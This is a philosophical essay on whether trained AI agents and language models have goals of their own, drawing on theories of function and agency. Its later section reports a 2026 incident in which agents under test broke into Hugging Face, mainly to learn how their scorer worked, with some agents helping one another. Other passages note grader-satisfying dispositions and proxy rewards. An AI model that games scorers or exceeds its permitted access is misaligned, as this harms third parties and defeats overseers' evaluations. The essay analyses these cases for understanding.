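Nahas and Sachs use a cannon to illustrate how machines generally differ from organisms. The barrel channels the energy of the explosion into moving the ball, but none of that energy goes into making or mending the barrel, so people have to do that work. Similarly, a trained network's weights channel a computation that does nothing to keep the chips from failing. On the organisational account, then, a standard reward-trained agent has no goals of its own. A candle flame comes closer to having goals, and a bacterium that fed and rebuilt itself would have them even if engineers had designed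 it.

One could reply that the agent's weights persist because of what the agent did, since training retained them for earning reward. But Mossio and Bich's account would require the policy to depend on its own activity to stay in existence, and a policy that never earned any reward would last as long as the disk that stored it. The rewards explain why the policy has its particular weights, but not why it continues to exist.

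The reply is stronger if the company deletes networks that score badly. But a cook may keep and sharpen only the knives that cut well, and we wouldn't say those knives maintain themselves. Perhaps the network and the company together form a self-maintaining system, in which the network earns the money that pays for its electricity. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems, might achieve closure. The network would then have a function in the company, as a heart does in an animal, but the goal of staying in existence would belong to the company.

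### Rewarding an agent for staying in range

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* ties reward to the agent's internal condition. A programmer chooses a variable *h*, such as the charge in a robot's battery, and a set point for it. The agent's *drive*, *D*, measures how far the variable is from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$R_{t+1} = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

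Suppose the set point is a charge of 80%, and the drive is the square of the distance from it. If the robot charges from 30% to 50%, its drive falls from 2,500 to 900, so the reward is 1,600. If it charges from 60% to 80%, its drive falls from 400 to 0, so the reward is 400. The same amount of charge brings a larger reward when the robot is running low, much as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal.

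Mossio and Bich point out that a mechanism counts as homeostatic if it keeps a variable within some range, regardless of whether a designer chose the range or the system needs it to survive. A robot trained to keep its battery charge within a range looks more like it has needs, but the programmer could replace the battery with a counter in the robot's memory and training would work the same way. To show that the robot's goals were its own, we would have to show that it would cease to exist if it left the range, and that by staying in range it maintains the parts that do the regulating.

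A robot with an empty battery still exists, and someone can recharge it a year later. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, says that living things, unlike inert objects, can't shut down their processes and still persist. This seems too strong, because clinics freeze human embryos for years and some later grow into healthy children. Still, a thawed embryo resumes building and repairing itself, unlike a recharged robot, which continues to wear out.

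### Agents that repair themselves

Suppose the coffee robot starts to charge for deliveries, buys spare motors with the money and fits them itself. It might do this only to deliver more coffee, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. To satisfy the organisational account, the robot would have to keep producing or repairing the parts that make its activity possible. Avoiding shutdown wouldn't be enough, because a robot that hides from the technician will still break down eventually.

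It is unclear how many of those parts the robot would have to maintain. Mossio and Bich say that organisms maintain "at least some" of the constraints that enable their activity. A tapeworm has no gut and relies on its host to digest its food, so the robot's reliance on a factory for its motors can't be a decisive objection. Mossio and Bich accept that if closure turned out to exist outside biology, purposes would too.

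Bich now thinks that closure is too narrow a basis for purposes, because organisms also control which of their processes to run as conditions change. This revision doesn't make it easier for an ordinary game-playing agent to qualify as having purposes. Many trained agents adjust their behavior well to their circumstances, but Bich is interested in control as a way for a system to maintain itself.

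Even for the robot that fits its own motors, delivering coffee might not be a goal of its own. On the organisational account, its own goal would be to keep itself going, and deliveries would serve that goal only by paying for motors. If customers stopped paying and the robot went on delivering until it broke down, it would be acting against its own purpose. Yet delivering coffee might be what it pursued most persistently. People also pursue goals even when doing so harms their health, and those goals are still theirs. The account is more useful for identifying which systems have purposes than for identifying what those purposes are.

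### Norms among habits

Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour as well as to the body. A habit can sustain itself because each time we act on it, we strengthen the connections in the brain that make us act on it again, much as a river carves out a deeper bed that then channels more of the water. They think a single such habit is more like a parasite than a subject with purposes. Norms in a fuller sense arise when many habits depend on one another, so that acting on one can support or undermine the rest.

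A violinist might practise every morning, play in a quartet and teach, with each habit helping to keep the others going. If she starts staying out late, her health may not suffer, but she misses practice, then plays badly in the quartet and loses interest in teaching. Staying out late is a mistake by the standard of her web of habits, even though it doesn't threaten her survival.

The robot at the fork can acquire one such habit by drift, when the rewards for going left and right are equal. On Millikan's account that habit has no function, and for Barandiaran and Rama it would be at most a parasite, because the robot has no other habits that depend on it. An agent with many interdependent habits would be a better candidate, as long as it kept learning. Once developers freeze its weights, its habits no longer strengthen with use or fade with disuse.

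They also set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The agent must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action when something disturbs it, and end it in a way that makes sense, such as by moving on after success. The CoinRun agent clearly adjusted to obstacles, but it ran through the permeable wall without any sign of having arrived. Moving right also has no end point at which the agent could succeed.

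In Barandiaran and Rama's account, a living body supports the web of habits, and the habits contribute to the body in turn. So although the web's norms aren't simply norms of survival, we would need a further argument to show that an agent without a living body could have them.

### Field theory

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) drop the requirement of self-maintenance. They start from two features of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. A bacterium swimming towards food shows *persistence* because it often strays off course but recovers and continues, on average, towards the food. It shows *plasticity* because it can set out from anywhere the food has spread. A thrown ball has no persistence, since it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind.

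Both features come in degrees. Nahas and Sachs report that Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. A robot is highly persistent if it turns the right way nine times out of ten when it would do so only half the time by chance.

According to McShea and Babcock, a *field* makes this possible by surrounding the thing with a large structure that guides it wherever it goes. A homing torpedo follows the sound spreading from a ship. A dung beetle steers by the Milky Way as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from other beetles that might steal it. The beetle needs a nervous system that responds to the stars, but it couldn't work out its heading from its nervous system alone. McShea and Babcock therefore reject the choice between purposes that come from inside an organism and purposes that come from outside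 it. They also deny that only living things can have purposes.

On this view, a trained agent can have a goal whether or not it maintains itself. The agent that learned to reach yellow things in a maze plausibly has a goal, to the extent that it finds them from different starting points and recovers from wrong turns. It doesn't matter who chose its rewards, or whether it learned from rewards at all.

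But a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, from any point on the side. Defenders of field theory can say that the marble is goal-directed only to a small degree, but then they need to explain what the agent has more of. The theory also leaves open whose goal it is. Even if the ship's sound and the torpedo's steering together explain how the torpedo reaches the ship, sinking the ship may be only the navy's purpose and not the torpedo's. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a goal must originate in an agent, so machines that correct their own course are a poor model for the purposes of living things.

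### Functions "for itself" and interests

In his dialogue with Wentworth and Kumar, Petersen says that a system has a function *for itself* if it somehow benefits when the function is performed. Driving nails benefits the carpenter and not the hammer, whereas pumping blood benefits the animal that has the heart. Petersen admits he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line between a tool and a part of its user. Some philosophers think a notebook can be part of a person's mind, so perhaps a hammer can be part of a carpenter.

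Kumar says that the hammer *does* have the function of driving nails for itself, but in a different sense. He means that the way its matter is arranged makes it suitable for driving nails, whether or not the hammer gains anything. Someone who says that a network has a goal "for itself" might therefore mean either that its structure fixes the goal or that reaching the goal is good for the network.

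We also need to know what counts as a benefit. If it just means fulfilling a purpose, the definition is circular. On the organisational account, it could mean helping the system keep existing. That works fairly well for bacteria, but listening to music can benefit a person without making her live any longer.

Benefit matters because it bears on whether switching the agent off, or stopping it from reaching its goal, could be bad *for the agent*. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* describes a similar debate among environmental philosophers about plants. Some argue that a tree has interests, even if it feels nothing, because its parts work together to keep it alive, and that water can therefore be literally good for it. Their critics reply that a chef's knife also has parts that work together for a purpose. We say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, but we mean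 that this keeps it useful to us.

John Basl accepts that artefacts have interests. On his theory, something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and its ends are what selection favoured in its ancestors. If we extended this theory to training, reaching the lever would be good for the agent in the hallway. Moosavi notes that Bedau's crystals count against the theory, because they could undergo natural selection but hardly anyone thinks they have interests. Other philosophers hold that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. If they are right, neither training nor self-repair would be enough to give an agent interests.

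In animals too, selection can favour a trait that doesn't benefit the individual that has it, as with the honeybee's sting. A male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating. If she eats him, he tends to mate for longer and father more of her offspring. For Millikan, the somersault has a function because it helped earlier males pass on the genes for it. But it destroys the spider that performs it, so it contributes nothing to his self-maintenance. Defenders of the organisational account could say that the self-maintaining system includes his offspring as well as him. But the somersault would then serve the line of spiders, and it still wouldn't benefit him.

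Training can produce the same kind of conflict. If a company rewards a warehouse robot only for speed, the robot may learn to take corners so fast that it wears out its motors. On Millikan's theory, cornering fast has the function of saving time, and it performs that function well. The robot's training doesn't imply that the robot gains anything by cornering fast.

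## Language models trained in several stages

The warehouse robot learned from a single kind of reward, but developers usually train a large language model in several stages that reward different things. Every stage adjusts the same weights, so a single habit, such as answering questions correctly, can have several histories of selection.

### What each stage favours

In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of the model's error is

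$$-\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", of which 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *p* and "Sydney" the rest, its average error on these sentences is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Pre-training would therefore adjust a model that always named the right capital, because such a model would be worse at predicting what people write.

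Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and most still write "Warsaw". A model whose task is to name the capital now makes a mistake when it answers "Warsaw", while a model whose task is to predict the next word is still doing well. Williams thinks the second description fits a model that has only had pre-training, since pre-training strengthened its dispositions to produce probable text. True answers are often probable, so there was selection *of* true answers, but the selection was *for* probable ones. Sober's toy similarly selects green balls only because it sorts by size and the smallest balls happen to be green.

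In the next stage, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several responses to the same prompt, for instance by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings, and its scores then serve as the reward for the language model. Suppose that "Canberra" scores 1 and "Sydney" scores 0. By the formula for the robot at the fork, the average change is α*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1. So this training doesn't settle at 0.7, but keeps pushing the model towards answering "Canberra" every time. (Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model, which stops the push earlier.)

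Developers also train models on long tasks whose results a program can check. For example, a model repairing software might run a command, read the output, edit a file and run another command, and receive a reward only if the software passes its tests at the end. Suppose that in half its attempts the model finds the cause of the fault before editing, and 80% of those attempts succeed. In the other half it edits straight away, and 50% succeed. Finding the cause earns no reward in itself, but with a learning rate of 1 the average change in its favour is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075. Each success also strengthens any useless steps the model happened to take, but these are just as common in the failures, so over many attempts they gain nothing on average.

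The later stages of training mostly work on abilities the model already has. A model can write grammatical English before anyone ranks its answers, but the ranking helps preserve its grammar, since an update that damaged it would lower the scores. Natural selection preserves old traits in a similar way. If only recent selection determines a trait's function, the function of a chatbot's grammar may now be to produce answers that people like, even though the grammar first arose because it helped predict text.

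### Functions that involve the world

The function of predicting text seems to concern only text. In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about older computer programs. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up symbol after symbol without learning what any of them stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this problem for language models, whose internal states are *vectors*, or lists of numbers. They ask whether these states can be about things in the world regardless of how people interpret them, but don't claim that the models understand language or have minds.

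On this view, a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing. The information can come from testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. A language model also receives such testimony and passes it on. Learning or selection must also have given the state a function that depends on how things are in the world, since otherwise nothing would count as getting the world wrong.

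Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next token isn't such a function. They call it the model's *proximate* function and look for *ultimate* functions, which are broader tasks that the model performs by predicting tokens. They find these mainly in fine-tuning. If people reward a model for truthful answers, producing true statements becomes one of its functions, and a false statement is a failure even if it is what most people would have written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the question is how representations connect to the world and not just to one another, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

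Williams also thinks that fine-tuning makes the difference, and gives a causal explanation. When the most probable continuation of a sentence is false, its falsity has no effect on pre-training. But people who rank answers mark some of them down *because* they are false, so falsity helps cause the change in the weights during fine-tuning.

This argument depends on whether the raters can tell which answers are true and on what the reward model learns from their ratings. If the raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward the model for saying so. They also don't read most of the responses the model produces during reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores those. Suppose the raters always preferred true answers, but the true answers also tended to be longer, and the reward model learned only to give high scores to long answers. The language model would then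 learn to write long answers, and whether they were true would have made no difference to its weights. So to establish that a model has the function of telling the truth, we need to know which features of its answers affected the scores, not just the instructions the raters received.

Fine-tuning may not be necessary either. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the model developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting legal moves became a function of the model in its own right, because learning the rules was the most efficient way to predict the records.

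The same reasoning seems to apply beyond games. If a state can acquire the function of tracking a board because this helps to predict text about the game, another state could acquire the function of tracking capital cities because this helps to predict text about countries. A chameleon's pigment mechanism has the function of matching the color of the branch, even though the match matters only because it hides the animal. Similarly, part of a language model could have the function of corresponding to the world even if the model as a whole has only the function of predicting text.

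Williams accepts that a pre-trained model might start from the real capital of a country and then predict what an ill-informed writer would put instead. But it might instead rely only on which words tend to occur together. To find out, Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal states to fit either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its predictions more. Geography and word statistics can differ because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

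One experiment that Williams discusses comes close to this test. Researchers found patterns in two models that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed these patterns away from a city's true location, the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. But the models had only been pre-trained, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable rather than less accurate. They also didn't test the effect of changing the fit with word statistics.

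In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects to relying on fine-tuning for a different reason. Language models are so impressive that people ask whether they mean anything, and most of what makes them impressive comes from pre-training. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without being fine-tuned itself. Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything.

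This counts against the idea that fine-tuning suddenly gives meaning to everything in the model. But a thing's function doesn't depend on how much work went into building it. Dennett's vending machine got a new function just because its owners moved it to Panama. A short period of training could likewise give an old ability a new function, if the training affected why the ability persisted.

### The functions of words

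Grindrod suggests asking about the words a model produces instead of its internal states. On Millikan's theory, a statement gets its function of producing a true belief from the history of earlier statements, so the speaker doesn't need to have a particular thought at the time.

An ant that traces a sentence in the sand by chance hasn't copied one, so its trail doesn't have a sentence's function. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that chooses each word only from the word before it, because people's reasons for using a word play no real part in its choice. A large language model has picked up much subtler patterns in where people use each word, and these patterns depend partly on what the word is for. So when a chatbot writes "Your train leaves at 8.15", the functions of those words help explain why it wrote them. The sentence has the function of giving the reader a true belief about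 her train, whatever is going on inside the model.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues against this kind of conclusion. It holds that when a word has several meanings, only the speaker's intentions can settle which one is correct, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. Grindrod replies that how a conversation continues might settle what a word referred to. Millikan's theory also suggests an answer. If a model writes "bank" because the text so far is about a river, it has copied the uses of "bank" that concern rivers, and the word gets its function from those uses.

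Freire and colleagues object that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it doesn't establish whether the models do anything intentionally, so it can't justify ascribing mental properties to them. This is a good objection to anyone who infers a model's goals from its words, but it doesn't affect Grindrod's conclusion, since Grindrod sets mental states aside. If a chatbot writes "I want to help you", the sentence has the same function as when a person writes it, which is to give the reader a true belief about what the writer wants. The sentence can still be false, because the chatbot may want nothing.

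Millikan's theory of desire is about inner states, so it bears on a model's desires. But to apply it, we would need evidence about the model's inner states and what they do, as well as about the history of its words.

### When a language model becomes an agent

Butlin concluded in 2022 that pre-trained language models aren't agents, because their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. A chess student might practise by guessing each move in a book of old games before uncovering it. If she guesses a sacrifice that nobody played, the next position in the book is still the one that followed the real move. She may learn to predict good moves, but she never finds out where her own would have led. Pre-training works the same way, so a model can't learn from it to produce one word for the sake of what it can do afterwards.

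Butlin points out that this is easy to miss, because people use these models differently from how developers train them. When a model writes an essay, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Some translation programs use *beam search*, which compares several whole sentences before producing any output. But Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output, and the program doesn't choose the sentence for its effect on what it will have to translate next.

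Butlin says that a language model could produce outputs for the sake of later ones only if its outputs had affected its inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to provide both. The model writes a response one token at a time, each token becomes part of the next input, and the reward model scores the complete response. He mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned this way, but he doesn't say whether it is an agent.

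Whether a language model meets Butlin's criterion for agency depends on what we count as one output. If each token is an output, the model might meet it, for example by beginning a response with "There are two reasons" because this leads to a clearer answer. If the whole response is one output, the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a score, and its response doesn't affect the next prompt. This is a bandit problem, and Butlin says that systems for solving such problems aren't generally agents. His treatment of translation favours counting whole responses.

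Training on long tasks removes this doubt. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that since 2023 language models have become more capable and more often work within systems that use tools. When a model learns to repair software by trial and error, what it reads next depends on which file it opens. Each complete command can therefore affect its later inputs, and training strengthens early commands because they lead to eventual success. Butlin's paper came out before this kind of training was common, but models trained this way in 2025 and 2026 seem to satisfy both of his conditions.

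Some systems that people call "AI agents" were never trained on whether they complete their tasks. A company can take a model that has never trained on long tasks, connect it to a web browser and tell it to book a hotel. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an early example, SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Developers can also train a model to imitate records of successful tasks, but Butlin denies that an imitator is an agent. By his criterion, two assistants could book hotels equally well even though only one of them is an agent.

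By this criterion, some of a model's outputs can count as actions while others don't, because each action has to result from the right kind of learning. A model that has learned to repair software through long tasks may be acting when it opens a file, but not when it writes a limerick it would have written the same way after pre-training alone.

### Instructions and the chameleon

A program that has learned a game pursues the same goal every time it runs, but a language model may have to find a software bug in one conversation and plan a holiday in the next. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an instruction to SayCan sets a goal instead of stating a fact, and say that this idea needs further investigation.

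Millikan's chameleon example suggests how instructions might work, though applying her theory to them is an extrapolation and not a published finding. The chameleon's pigment mechanism has the *relational* function of matching the skin to the background, and a brown branch gives it the *adapted* function of turning the skin brown. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of different requests. The rewarded outcomes vary from task to task, but the model is always rewarded when the outcome matches the request. If this pattern of reward is why training strengthened the model's disposition to do what users ask, that disposition has the relational function of bringing about whatever a request describes, and a particular request gives it an adapted function.

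For example, suppose a company trains an assistant on thousands of simulated booking sites because it wants a product that people will pay for. A user, Ana, has a job interview in Leeds and asks for the cheapest train that arrives before ten on Friday. While the assistant acts on her request, its disposition to do what users ask has the adapted function of getting that ticket. This is true even if nobody has made this exact request before, just as a chameleon's skin can have the adapted function of matching a pattern of lichen that is new to chameleons.

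To book the train, the assistant has to keep track of what it is looking for. Some state inside it may stand for the ticket and guide its choices on the booking site. That state would have the *derived* proper function of getting the ticket, as the chameleon's brown skin has the function of hiding it. The state is a directive representation if a request for a different train would have produced a correspondingly different state, which would have guided the assistant to that train. Getting the ticket would then be a goal of the assistant, and not just a function of one of its dispositions.

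If the assistant misreads the date and plans a trip for the following Friday, the state that guides it represents the wrong ticket. The assistant may carry out this plan perfectly, but it failed to form the plan it was supposed to form.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can give a model a new function for the length of a conversation. They rely on research suggesting that models learn from such examples in a way equivalent to adjusting their weights. If instructions give a model adapted functions, it doesn't need to learn anything during the conversation, because its disposition to follow instructions already has a function from earlier training. The request only determines what that function requires in that conversation.

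### Whose goal the ticket is

Although Ana wants the ticket, the assistant doesn't merely borrow its goal from her. The rewards would have strengthened the same disposition if a program had written all the requests in training and nobody had wanted to go anywhere. If Ana types "Leeds" when she means "Leek", a disposition that training selected for matching the words of a request has the adapted function of getting a ticket to Leeds, although nobody wants one. As with the mistyped reward for the lever, the function doesn't depend on anyone intending that outcome.

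Training could also have selected for something closer to what users want. People who rank responses may prefer an assistant that asks whether Ana meant Leeds, or one that warns her that the cheapest train is often late. The assistant's function might then be to serve the purpose behind the request, which includes getting Ana to her interview on time. A program that only checks whether the ticket matches the request wouldn't favour either behaviour. Many assistants have been through both kinds of training, so we can't tell from the request alone how far their function extends. The experiments on o3 also raise the possibility that training produced a disposition to satisfy the grader, and that the model uses requests mainly as evidence of what the grader rewards.

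The theories disagree about which parts of this story are the assistant's own:

| Theory | The company's aim of selling a useful product | The disposition to do what users ask | The goal of getting Ana's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts have only borrowed ends | The company's | Imposed by the company | Ana's |
| Millikan's theory | Gives the assistant a function as a tool | The assistant's own, with a function from training | Also the assistant's own, if an inner state directs it towards the ticket |
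| Butlin's instrumental view | Not a goal of the assistant | Makes the assistant an agent, if it comes from reward over whole tasks | Also the assistant's own, as what success in this task requires |
| Wentworth's proposal about present structure | The assistant's own only if it helps to describe its behaviour briefly | The assistant's own, if it gives a short description | Also the assistant's own, as one case of the disposition |
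| The organisational account | The company's | Not a purpose of the assistant | Ana's |

On Wentworth's proposal, the general disposition matters more than any single ticket because "do what the request describes" is much shorter than a list of separate goals for a million requests. Anyone who has the requests can use that short description to predict what the assistant will try to do. On the organisational account, the assistant has no goal here because booking trains doesn't keep it in existence.

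Freire and colleagues use the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives "remain grounded in human design and use". The assistant fits this description, but that doesn't settle whether its goals are borrowed. The facts that people designed the training and Ana supplied the request show only where the goals came from, as with the sheepdog's urge to herd.

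The company can also influence the booking more directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that some commercial chatbots add hidden instructions to whatever the user types. Suppose the hidden instruction is to choose a partner company's trains, which cost more. The assistant then can't follow both this instruction and Ana's, just as a chameleon lying half on a branch and half on a leaf can't match both. What it is supposed to do depends on how training rewarded it when such instructions conflicted. If training always favoured the company's instruction, the assistant performs its function when it buys the more expensive ticket, even though Ana has good reason to complain.

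Once Ana has her ticket, the assistant has nothing left to do to fulfil her request, just as a chameleon no longer has to be brown after it leaves the branch. If the assistant went on buying tickets to Leeds, it would resemble the agent that kept collecting keys when it had enough to open every chest. Her request would explain why it bought the first ticket, but to explain the others we would have to look at what else its training had favoured.

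## How to describe the goals of trained agents

Someone who says that the coffee robot's goal is to get coffee to people's desks could mean any of five things:

- *The design claim:* the robot's designers wanted it to get coffee to desks.
- *The selection claim:* training retained the robot's dispositions because they got coffee to desks.
- *The representation claim:* the robot contains a state that represents coffee on a desk and directs its actions towards that outcome.
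- *The prediction claim:* we can best predict the robot's behaviour by supposing that it seeks to get coffee to desks.
- *The benefit claim:* getting coffee to desks is good for the robot.

While the robot works well, it hardly matters which of these claims the speaker means. But the claims need different evidence, and they lead us to expect different behavior when the robot moves to a new building.

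We can check the design claim by asking the designers or reading their plans. We would refute it if we found that they really wanted to record how staff move around the office and used coffee as a pretext. The robot's behaviour could not refute it, because people can try to build a coffee robot and end up with one that pours every cup away. In a new building, the claim helps us predict what the designers will try to fix, but it helps us predict what the robot will do only if they built the robot they intended.

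The best evidence for the selection claim is a record of training, including what triggered the rewards. Suppose a pressure pad on each desk triggered the rewards. Training would then have retained the same trips if the cups had held sand, so it favoured the trips because they put weight on desks. The selection claim mainly helps us predict how further training will change the robot. If weight on a desk no longer triggers rewards, the trips should become rarer.

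To test the representation claim, we would look for a state inside the robot that varies with the desk it is heading for. If we changed this state from desk 12 to desk 14 and the robot turned round and went to desk 14, that would be good evidence for the claim. If changing such states made no difference, or the robot only ever reacted to what was in front of it, the claim would probably be false. If the claim is true, we can expect the robot to look for another route when someone blocks a corridor. We can also expect it to bring the coffee to the wrong person if somebody swaps two desks overnight and it doesn't notice.

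We can test the prediction claim without knowing anything about the robot's internal workings or history. We compare "it is trying to get coffee to desks" with rival descriptions, and reject the claim if a rival such as "it follows the blue line on the floor" predicts the robot's moves better. A goal description can predict behavior perfectly in one set of conditions and badly in another, as "it is trying to get the coin" did for the CoinRun agent. So we learn most from conditions where the descriptions predict different moves, such as a building where the blue line leads away from the desks.

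The benefit claim depends on what, if anything, can be good for a robot. If only beings with feelings can benefit, we need evidence that the robot has feelings. If benefit consists in staying in existence, we need evidence that deliveries help keep the robot in existence. Evidence that the robot lacks what the correct view requires would refute the claim. We can't predict what the robot will do from the benefit claim alone. Most smokers would benefit from quitting, but it doesn't follow that they will quit.

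### METR's attribution of motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing answers. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task.)

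Much of the evidence comes from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. METR took 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour and had other AI agents tag each motive in their reasoning. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The AI classifier also assigned each agent one main motive, which was understanding or getting access to the scorer for around 60% of them and solutions or records for roughly 30%. So "primarily" describes a majority of these agents, and the roughly 700 that took part in the attack needn't all have had the same motive.

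The design claim is false here. OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to one intended method, and the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The evidence hardly bears on the selection claim, because METR and OpenAI agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose. Training may have rewarded these agents for working out how scorers operate, which would fit the o3 experiments, but we would need the training records to know.

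The chains of thought partly support the representation claim. An agent's reasoning mentions the scorer, and the agent reads this text as it decides what to do next. The text could therefore be a directive representation in Millikan's sense, with the rest of the model as its consumer. To test this, researchers could rewrite a line of the reasoning and see whether the agent acts differently. METR couldn't query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident.

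The prediction claim has the strongest support, because of a mistake the agents made. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check their method. As far as METR knows, there was no such check. If we supposed that the agents only wanted the answers, we would have expected them to stop looking. They went on investigating the scorer, which is what we would have expected if we supposed that they wanted to pass and knew about their false belief.

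This suggests that understanding the scorer was a means to passing. But some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, and one called this "altruistic". We could test whether an agent wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake by convincing it that every agent had already passed and seeing if it kept investigating.

Nothing in the evidence supports the benefit claim. One agent reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps already near zero, and that sacrificing itself was therefore rational. This reasoning may explain its choice, but it doesn't show that passing would have been good for the agent.

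METR had no time to inspect the classifications of motive carefully. The AI agents that did the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and METR worried that this made that agent's reasoning look better than it was.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed comparing "agent" and "device" explanations. Langosco and colleagues later adapted this comparison for their grid.

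Orseau and colleagues tested it on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis as on the device hypothesis. The device hypothesis fit better when the triangle ran in circles, and also when it turned at every wall, even though that behaviour could be described as wanting to avoid walls. The agent hypothesis still fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

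The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the calculation allowed goals to change along the way, and as a device if it didn't. Orseau and colleagues also assumed that agents make their mistakes at random. A chess beginner who is trying to win but loses his queen to the same trap in every game doesn't fit this assumption well.

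MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision among *n* options, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

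Here π is the system's actual policy, *s* is what it observes and *d* is what it does. The utility function *U* scores each outcome by how well it meets the supposed goal. The model policy π<sub>β</sub> is as random as it can be for a given level of success at *U*, and β sets that level. Using the β that best predicts the system's behaviour allows a clumsy system to count as having a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model policy that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for two options.

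A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score instead. MEG is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, and it falls as a goal becomes easier to achieve. For example, anyone who throws a stone from a boat hits the water, so hitting the water is poor evidence of aim.

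The measure also depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

They also prove a theorem that helps explain why means and ends are hard to tell apart. Suppose a courier can affect a patient's recovery only by getting medicine to the hospital. She will score at least as high for delivering the medicine as for curing the patient, even if she cares only about the patient. To find out which she cares about, we would have to change the situation, for example by telling her on the way that the patient has already recovered.

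Both methods test the prediction claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a measure of it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right about these two methods, and it is a reason not to treat a high score as proof of what is inside the system. The prediction claim can still stand, since it is only about how well a description fits.

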